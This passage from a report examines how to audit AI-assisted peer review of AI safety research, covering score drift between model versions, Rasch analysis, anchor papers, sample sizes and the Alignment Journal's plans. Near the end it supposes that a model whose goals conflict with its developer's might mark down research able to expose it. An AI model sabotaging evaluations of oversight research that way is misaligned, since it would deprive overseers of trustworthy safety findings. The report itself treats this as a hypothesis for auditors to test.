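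To see whether the penalties could change decisions, the team simulated a venue that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI rating. They then added a statement to one accepted paper at a time, disclosing that an AI agent had done the research. Some accepted papers would fall below the cutoff on a second run even without the statement, so the team subtracted that share. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the statement caused a further 8 to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected.

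The result for Jev depended on how the venue converted Jev's output into a score. When the venue used the most likely rating, the statement caused 13% of accepted papers to lose their place. When it used the average of all possible ratings, weighted by Jev's probabilities, 77% lost their place. That average fell by only 0.44 points, but it fell for nearly every paper, and many accepted papers were just above the cutoff. An auditor therefore has to test the score in the form the conference will use.

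### Damaged grant proposals

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested whether a model detects changes that should matter. They took six real proposals submitted to a British research funder and weakened them in 42 ways, such as inflating a budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanations of acronyms. Because the proposals were confidential, they used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that could run on an isolated computer.

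The model's reports criticised the change or an obvious consequence of it only 21% of the time. Giving the model one group of sections at a time worked best, with an average detection score of 0.29 out of 1. A single prompt for the whole proposal scored 0.17, as did a simulated panel of five reviewers with different priorities, despite its higher cost. Detection was best when the proposal no longer matched the funding call (0.41), though the team had created those mismatches by editing the call. It was worst for unclear writing (0.06). The reports never criticised missing explanations of acronyms, perhaps because the model could infer their meanings.

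These rates probably understate what current models can do, since AAAI's system found 64% of planted errors. As in the AAAI test, other models judged whether a report had caught the problem, although Thorne and colleagues also checked 50 of those judgements by hand.

Repeated runs also showed that, with the single prompt, differences between versions of the proposals accounted for 14% of the variance in scores, and the rest was variation between runs. Reviewing by section raised the proposals' share to 50%. Averaging about six runs of the single prompt would improve reliability as much, but it wouldn't catch problems the model misses every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* found the same limit in essay marking, where one or two runs were usually enough for a consistent score, and further runs did not make the models as accurate as a second trained human.

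### Criticism from the appendix

Repeated reviewing can also show which parts of a paper a model's criticisms come from. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic review 800 papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. They then asked each model to name the section each criticism in its report came from.

For ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reports from ICLR 2021 to 2024. The share for OpenAI's older GPT-5 stayed below 30%, so use of the appendix seems to have grown with newer models. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's criticisms drew on the appendix whether the team gave it the paper through the chat website, a coding tool or either of two kinds of direct access.

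Calling all of this "bias" may be too strong. Only 14% of the models' criticisms relied on the appendix alone. Many of the others compared it with the main text, which can expose real inconsistencies. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct or whether they affected the scores. The human and AI reports also covered different papers from different years. An auditor could test the appendix's effect on scores by having a model review each paper with and without it, leaving the main text unchanged.

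The habit may already be visible in submitted reports. In ICLR 2027 reports by human reviewers, 27.6% of criticisms involved the appendix. If 8.4% of reviewers' own criticisms still involved it, and 62% of those from models did, about 36% of all criticisms would have to come from models. This estimate is rough, because appendices and reviewing habits may also have changed.

### How similar are AI-generated reports?

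Baumann and colleagues compared human reports on 60 ICLR 2026 papers with reports generated by GPT-5.1 and Claude. They measured similarity in meaning and wording on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Reports compared | Human | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| On the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| On different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |

The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reports on 21.7% of the papers, while every comparable phrase in the human reports appeared on fewer than 1%. Some of this difference is expected because one model wrote all of Claude's reports, while the human reports came from many people with their own stock phrases. But the same repetition happens when many reviewers use the same model. The difference was much smaller among real ICLR 2026 reports, where those labelled fully AI-generated had a similarity of 0.49 across papers,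 compared with 0.47 for the others.

The models' scores also correlated more with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). If two human scores correlate at about 0.2, as at ICLR 2027, and the models agreed only because they tracked the same quality as people, the models' scores should correlate with each other at about 0.1. The higher correlation suggests that the models share errors or a standard that people don't use. With only 60 papers, however, the true correlation with human scores could be 0.3, which would explain nearly all of the agreement between models. The same study found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a model had rewritten them, even though the science had not improved.

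### Do newer models still give high scores?

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compares four models on 7,083 ICLR papers. It considers each model's average score, its accuracy on each paper and its ranking of the papers separately.

The older GPT-4o, which gave nearly every ICLR 2025 paper in the test by Sharma and colleagues a score of 6 to 7, did badly on all three. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) tested three newer models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted for talks, which ICLR reserves for its best papers.

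| Median score (0 to 10) | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged for each paper | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude no longer overrated the rejected papers, while Gemini scored about two points higher. None of the three distinguished posters from talks. The comparison favours the human scores, because they average several reports and helped determine the decisions, whereas each model reviewed each paper once.

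Guo tested twenty models released between February and November 2026 on ICLR 2027 papers that were still under review, so the outcomes could not have affected the models' scores. ICLR now uses a scale from 1 to 4, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. On 24 papers, the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reports. Human reviewers gave a 2 or a 3 in 60 of 72 reports, so part of the models' narrow range comes from the scale.

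The newest OpenAI models no longer scored papers generously. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. They also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of their 40 reports on award-winning papers that they didn't recognise, so their scores barely separated strong papers from weak ones.

Guo recovered some of the missing information by asking each model for the paper's percentile among all submissions. The percentiles varied far more than the scores did. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected ICLR 2026 paper, the two models' scores identified the accepted paper about half the time, no better than chance, while their percentiles did so 66% and 72% of the time. On 99 ICLR 2027 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer's scores. The difference was just short of statistical significance,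 and some of the human reviewers may have used AI.

### Rescoring anchor papers after an update

Companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic, for example, released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. The earliest, Opus 4.6, gave a score of 3 or 4 to 62% of 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 papers, and the latest, Opus 5.5, gave such a score to 10% of them. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. On a smaller set of about two dozen papers, running the same version again moved at most five between accept and reject.

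About 24% of all initial human scores at ICLR 2027 were a 3 or 4, so by that standard the old Opus was too generous and the new one too harsh. Part of the change in scores came from the criticisms each version wrote. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reports and had each version score both sets of criticisms. Replacing the old criticisms with the new ones lowered the share of 3s and 4s by 35 percentage points on average. Using GPT-6.1 Sol as the scorer gave the same result. The new reports listed more than twice as many weaknesses as the old ones, and a similar proportion of those weaknesses had support in the paper.

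A conference can detect drift in a model's review scores by keeping a set of anchor papers and having the model rescore them after every update. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes the general method, in which the items and their human scores stay fixed, so any change in the model's scores must come from a change in the model.

A few anchors may be enough to detect a shift in scores between model versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* had pairs of model versions score the same essays and found that 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points on a scale of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. The auditor has to score the anchors with the old version while it is still available, and one provider withdrew a model during that study.

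The right response depends on what changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open models on research proposals and suggest checking about 200 anchor scores in this order:

- If nearly all the scores are now the same, stop using the new version. One update of the model Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.
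- If the ranking changed by more than repeated runs of one version would change it, score all the papers again with the new version.
- If only the average moved, adjust for the difference.

They also found that an update to the Qwen model made it more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, so new versions are not always harsher.

The anchors have to resemble the papers that the model will review. The gap between the two Opus versions was 14 percentage points on 21 older ICLR papers, but 52 on current submissions, so a conference relying on the older papers would have badly underestimated the drift. An update to another model, Gemma, showed the opposite problem. It looked stricter on specially constructed anchors than on ordinary proposals.

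Published papers are risky anchors because a model may remember them. Given only the titles of 60 past ICLR submissions, Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27, all correctly. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting all 11 past papers that it claimed to recognise, when about five would have been expected. Unpublished papers, used with their authors' permission, would avoid this problem.

### Treating models as examiners

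Educational testing has long dealt with examiners who mark the same answers differently. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. Applied to peer review, it says:

log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = paper quality − reviewer severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for *k*

Suppose a paper is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from an average reviewer, so the right-hand side is zero. For a reviewer whose severity is one unit higher, the right-hand side is −1, and the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall to about 0.37. If that reviewer gives one of those two scores, it will be a 4 about 27% of the time. The additive model treats all steps on the scale as equal, but this model has a separate threshold for each score, so moving from 3 to 4 can be harder than moving from 5 to 6.

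A language model can be added to the formula as another reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that testing frameworks already treat automated markers this way, and require evidence of their agreement, severity and fairness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the formula separately to human and model ratings of summaries, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to judgements of hate speech. Every model can also score every paper, which makes models easier to compare than conference reviewers, who have few papers in common.

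*LLM Judges as Raters* had twelve models each score 977 essays three times. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a conventional agreement check would have made them look almost interchangeable. The Rasch analysis showed that they differed greatly in severity. On a second collection, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

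A single severity figure doesn't fully describe a model. In that second collection, the models compressed the scale on two sets of essays, didn't compress it on a third and exaggerated the differences on a fourth. The basic Rasch model also assumes that all reviewers are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. In the repeated runs described at the start of this section, some language models varied more than twice as much as others, which violates this assumption. More flexible versions of the Rasch model estimate each reviewer's consistency separately. *Rating the Raters* takes a stricter view and treats poor fit as evidence about the raters or the questions that shouldn't be adjusted away.

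### From a known prompt to a real report

All these tests audit a model under instructions the auditor chose, and the instructions can matter as much as the model. Guo's prompt included a sentence telling models not to inflate or deflate scores. Removing it raised the share of papers scoring 3 or 4 by 8 to 21 percentage points in the four models tested. Gemini 4 Argon favoured accepting 33% of the papers in Guo's study but 80% in the study by Leysen and colleagues, which used other papers, instructions and settings and a different scale. In the grant study, reviewing by section lowered the same model's scores by about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

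At a real conference, an auditor doesn't know what instructions a reviewer gave the model or whether it was given the whole paper. The reviewer may then adopt the model's score, change it or ignore it. This may explain why, in Sharma and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's own scores were 1.62 points above human scores, while scores in real AI-assisted reports were only 0.24 points above. To predict the 0.24-point gap from the 1.62-point gap, an auditor would need to know what reviewers asked their models to do and how often they kept the model's score.

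## Can these audits be run where AI safety research is judged?

The studies described so far mostly use thousands of papers from large conferences. Safety papers are only part of what these conferences receive, and the other bodies that judge safety research handle far fewer papers. There appears to be no published estimate of the score advantage on safety papers alone. Producing one would require venues that review enough papers and record enough about their reviewers.

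### Conferences, a journal and a fellowship

Safety researchers publish at machine-learning conferences and their workshops, in traditional journals, and informally on preprint servers and sites such as the Alignment Forum. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field, and that conferences rely on a restricted, rushed and weakly motivated pool of reviewers. They also argue that workshops filter papers poorly and that online readers rarely give close expert attention to anything but the most popular work. The founders are promoting a competing venue, so their account is not neutral. But they are right that some safety research never goes through formal review, and work that appears only on a forum has no review scores to audit.

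Researchers will still need conferences for work that the Alignment Journal declines, which includes a lot of practical safety testing. Under the journal's scope statement, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors decline benchmark papers, tests of models' capabilities that bring no theoretical advance, and studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory.

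Funders and fellowship programmes judge proposals, so their reviewers have no results to check. One example is the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, describes a December 2025 selection round for which researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute wrote proposals. The selectors did not know that a language model had written two of the 74 proposals. One came 37th and the other last. The team had chosen these two from 40 that the model wrote, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's ability.

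### How many papers an audit needs

With the NeurIPS 2014 variances, the gap between two reports on one paper has a standard deviation of about 1.74 points on a ten-point scale. An audit has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true advantage is about 2.8 times the standard error, which gives:

papers needed = (2.8 × 1.74 / score advantage)²

| Papers with one report of each kind | Smallest advantage the audit would usually detect (points) |
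|---|---|
| 74 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 380 | 0.25 |
| 1,200 | 0.14 |

The studies of ICLR 2024 and 2025 found gaps of 0.14 to 0.34 points. With 100 papers, an audit would detect an advantage of 0.14 only about 13% of the time. A gap has to reach 0.34 points to be significant in a sample that small, so a small venue that published only its significant findings would overstate a true advantage of 0.14 more than twofold.

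Many papers won't have both kinds of report, because all their reviewers used a model or none did. The next table shows how many papers in total a venue would need to detect an advantage of 0.14. It assumes that reviewers on the same paper decide independently whether to use a model, and that papers with a more even mix of reports get more weight in the analysis.

| Share of reports that are AI-assisted | Papers needed with two reports each | Papers needed with four reports each |
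|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,800 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 800 |
| 90% | 6,700 | 2,200 |

The audit is harder when AI use is very common, because few unaided reports remain for comparison. This could be a particular problem in safety research, since the founders of the Alignment Journal describe alignment researchers as heavy users of AI.

A large conference might have enough papers. If 5% of the submissions to ICML 2026 were about safety, there would be about 1,200 of them, with almost four reports each. If half the reports were AI-assisted, 800 papers would be enough, provided the organisers knew exactly which reports those were. If they instead relied on a detector whose errors shrank the measured gap to 60% of the true advantage, as in the earlier example, they would need about 2,200 papers. They would then have to combine at least two years of submissions, and reviewers might switch to models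 that score differently during that time.

Outsiders who use ICLR's public reports have a similar problem. The ICLR study of research areas covers 50,289 papers and 55 topics, which would be about 900 papers per topic if they were spread evenly. Reviewers wrote the reports for the first three of its six conferences before ChatGPT came out. Topic also seems to affect a paper's chance of acceptance, so a conference-wide estimate of how AI use affects acceptance may be wrong for safety papers, even if the score advantage is the same for them as for other papers.

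An auditor with few safety papers could also use data from the rest of the conference. Suppose the score advantage is 0.24 points overall and varies between research areas with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 100 safety papers showed an advantage of 0.64, the best estimate for safety would be about 0.34, only a quarter of the way from 0.24 to 0.64, because the sample is so small. Chairs apply the same shrinkage to a reviewer with four reports. This works well if safety is a typical research area, but someone who suspects that models treat safety papers differently would not accept that assumption, and 100 papers are too few to test it.

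### What the Alignment Journal can check

The Alignment Journal has very few papers compared with a large conference, but much closer control over each review. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on October 22 that the journal was open for submissions. At about that time, its home page listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled.

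Even if the journal grew to 100 papers a year, with two reviewers each, and half of all reviewers used a model, detecting an advantage of 0.14 points would take about 24 years. Commissioning one AI-assisted and one unaided report on each of 1,200 papers instead would cost about $1.4 million. This assumes $600 per report, the rate in the founders' proposed payment schedule for an ordinary report on a 20-page paper submitted a week early.

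The founders acknowledge that they have too few users for statistical power. They plan to experiment and audit by hand instead, and several of their tentative plans would produce useful evidence.

Reviewers could use AI but would have to disclose it by ticking a box when they submit a report. With no ban to break, they would have less reason to lie than reviewers at ICML. However, everyone in the review discussion would see the answer, which could still discourage disclosure. The answer would also show little about how reviewers used AI unless the form listed different uses.

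The journal would also provide an AI report from a specialised service, but only after reviewers had submitted their own reports, so that it couldn't sway their first judgement. If reviewers then scored the paper again before reading one another's reports, the change in score would measure the AI report's influence.

This comparison needs far fewer papers because each reviewer's leniency and opinion of the paper mostly cancel out. If changes in score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an invented figure, 100 reports would be enough to detect an average change of 0.2. Reviewers might also change a score just because someone asked them to reconsider, so the journal would need a comparison group that reconsidered without an AI report. Many reviewers would already have consulted a chatbot, so the test would measure only the influence of the journal's own AI report.

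Auditing by hand works best for errors that an editor can confirm. The founders want a model to look for mistakes in new submissions that an editor could verify from a paragraph or two. If the model proves accurate, the system might later return flawed papers before an editor sees them, though authors could resubmit after considering the criticism. Editors could check a sample of the returned papers. If they found no unjustified returns among 50, the true rate of unjustified returns could still be as high as about 6%. They should also check some papers that the model passed, to learn what it missed. A hand audit can't reveal a score advantage of 0.14 points, because no single report would look wrong.

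Self-nomination and payment could also complicate an audit. Researchers can nominate themselves to review a paper, which may attract people who already like its approach. The proposed schedule pays $100 for each week that a report is early and doubles the payment for an excellent one, so reviewers could use AI to finish sooner and make their reports look more thorough. The founders intend to treat payment as an experiment, so they could check whether AI use rises with the bonuses.

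Outsiders may have trouble repeating these audits. The founders plan to publish aggregate data on the process, but discussions of rejected papers would stay confidential unless the authors chose to release them. Authors who felt unfairly treated would be the most likely to release theirs, so the public sample would contain too many disputed reviews.

By October 2026, the journal had introduced payment, early-submission bonuses and published review summaries. Its home page had no AI policy, and it is unclear whether the editors have adopted the disclosure box or the delayed AI report.

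### When models rank research ideas

Some research pipelines use models to discard ideas before any person reads them. Baig and colleagues built one to produce test material for their study, using Claude Opus 4.6. For the 45 research questions they kept, it reduced about 3,600 proposals to 135 in four steps:

1. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question in groups of four, and a model grader kept the best of each group. The grader saw the proposals in five different orders to reduce the effect of position.
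2. A model rated how closely each remaining proposal resembled real ones by safety researchers, as a rough measure of quality.
3. An AI agent chose three proposals per question, with some human feedback on variety.
4. The model rewrote each proposal ten times, and a model judge chose the best version.

A grader that is equally lenient toward every proposal does no harm here, but one that ranks proposals inaccurately does. If the grader's scores correlated at 0.2 with true quality, keeping the best of four would raise average quality by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for a perfect grader. The human reviewers at the end would never see the good proposals the grader had discarded. An auditor could estimate this loss by adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the final set without telling the reviewers which they were.

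Baig and colleagues then tested how well models choose between the surviving proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's work). Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair agreed with the preference 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of expert accuracy.

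The table shows five of the 19 models tested. Each model gave a probability that the first proposal was better, and the last two columns show the average change in that probability.

| Model | Correct choices | Change when the order was reversed (percentage points) | Change when the same order was repeated (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 8 | 8 |
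| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 24 | 19 |

Qwen's answers moved by 25 points when the order was reversed, but they moved by 16 points even when nothing changed. An audit that reversed the order once, without repeating the original, would have attributed this largely random variation to position.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%, as Fable 5 did. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. Accuracy also depended on the instructions. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own. Kimi K3 reached 66% after seeing examples of the researchers' ratings, although models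 given examples often fell back on simple rules, such as favoring techniques the researcher liked.

The tested models came out between October 2025 and July 2026, so the results don't cover newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

One bias that was easier to identify was the models' focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, which both they and the researchers had been instructed to avoid. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations suggested this focus in 42% of cases. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Hiding the question from the grader may therefore be an easy way to improve pipelines that ask a model for ideas on a question and then rank them.

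The models also seemed to recognise novelty without giving it much weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but almost not at all with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences closely followed their judgements of importance, which correlated with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23.

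### What an audit can learn when experts disagree

Before discussion, two researchers who had scored the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. Among researchers who felt strongly confident, agreement after discussion was 68%, and also requiring a score gap of at least two points raised it to the 77% in the final test.

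These figures limit what a comparison with human judgements can show. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher picks it with the same probability, making independent mistakes. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = accuracy² + (1 − accuracy)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right 62% of the time. A perfect judge would match a single researcher's choices only 62% of the time, so an auditor could mistake it for a poor judge.

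| Agreement between two experts | Implied accuracy of each | Measured score of a perfect judge | Measured score of a judge who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 62% | 57% |
| 68% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 77% | 87% | 87% | 72% |

Weak agreement also makes good and bad judges harder to tell apart. With perfect labels, an auditor would need about 80 pairs per judge to distinguish a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. If the labels came from researchers who agree with each other 53% of the time, the same two judges would score 57% and 52%, and the auditor would need about 1,600 pairs for each.

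Filtering improves the labels but leaves out the difficult choices. Funders mostly need help with proposals near the funding cutoff, where experts may agree little more often than chance, and rarely with proposals that a confident expert scores two points apart. A model could do well on the filtered pairs and still be useless near the cutoff.

The filtered labels also depend heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Four proposals appeared in ten pairs each. When Baig and colleagues removed all pairs containing them, estimated expert accuracy fell to about 70%, while Fable 5 scored 62%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 8, which could easily be chance with 52 pairs.

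Some disagreements have no correct answer. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by main cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which discussion can often resolve. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on future models, and 21% came from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. If two researchers value different things, an audit can show whose preferences a model's scores match but not whether those scores are right.

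Experts' agreement can also overstate their accuracy if they make the same mistakes. All ten researchers came from the MATS fellowship or the research centre Constellation, so they may have similar views about which safety problems matter.

Comparing a model with people by how much they agree has the same weakness. The founders of the Alignment Journal cite preliminary results from Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research. In those results, the strongest models' ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings correlated with each other. With about 40 papers, a measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Even a precise match would only show that a model predicts one person's rating about as well as another person does, which is a low standard if people rarely agree.

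Comparisons of AI-assisted and human-written reports on the same paper are less vulnerable to reviewer disagreement, which only adds noise that a larger sample can reduce. They still can't show which group's scores are closer to a safety paper's real merit.

### Is research about models a special case?

The main argument for special concern is that a model may have a stake in the result, because research on monitoring or restricting AI systems could affect how people treat it and its successors. If training had given the model goals that conflict with its developer's, it might mark down the work most likely to expose those goals. TASTE did not test for this, and the biases it found, towards an order or towards answering the question, could occur in any subject.

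Adding more AI reviewers would not necessarily help. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, studies when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI agent's actions even if no single reviewer shares the user's goals. Roughly, the user's interests have to be a weighted combination of the reviewers' interests, with no negative weights. Five copies of one model would meet this condition only if a single copy did. The result is about approving actions, not reviewing papers, but it shows why a panel needs reviewers with different interests, not just more of them.

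A second argument is that mistakes are harder to discover. Baig and colleagues note that safety research often involves forecasting risks from future AI systems, with no established facts to check the forecasts against. If a model wrongly recommends a method for detecting deception, nobody may notice until a future system deceives people, whereas someone would soon notice if a method for speeding up a program didn't work. Human reviewers can make such mistakes too, but a widely used model could make the same one across many papers.

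Human reviewers are not neutral either. Safety researchers judge work that competes with their own, and some work for companies whose products are under study. AI reviews may also be better than the human ones they replace. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better, by every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. If that holds for safety papers, keeping AI out of their review would mean missing errors that models could have caught. But a thorough review can still give a badly judged overall score, and the models in TASTE differed most from the researchers in deciding which safety problems matter.

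The present evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about errors that nobody can check than about models protecting themselves. Some forms of self-interest are also easier to test than the average score advantage. An auditor could take 100 papers that report a safety flaw in some company's model, make a copy of each with only the company and model names changed, and have a model from one of the two companies review each version twice. If repeated scores of the same version had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the effect were similar across papers, this test would usually detect a shift of 0.14 points. The comparison of reviewers' reports needs 1,200 papers to detect a shift of that size.

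As with anchor papers, unpublished work would be safer. The test would miss a bias against safety research as a whole, because that bias would lower the scores of both versions of each paper equally.
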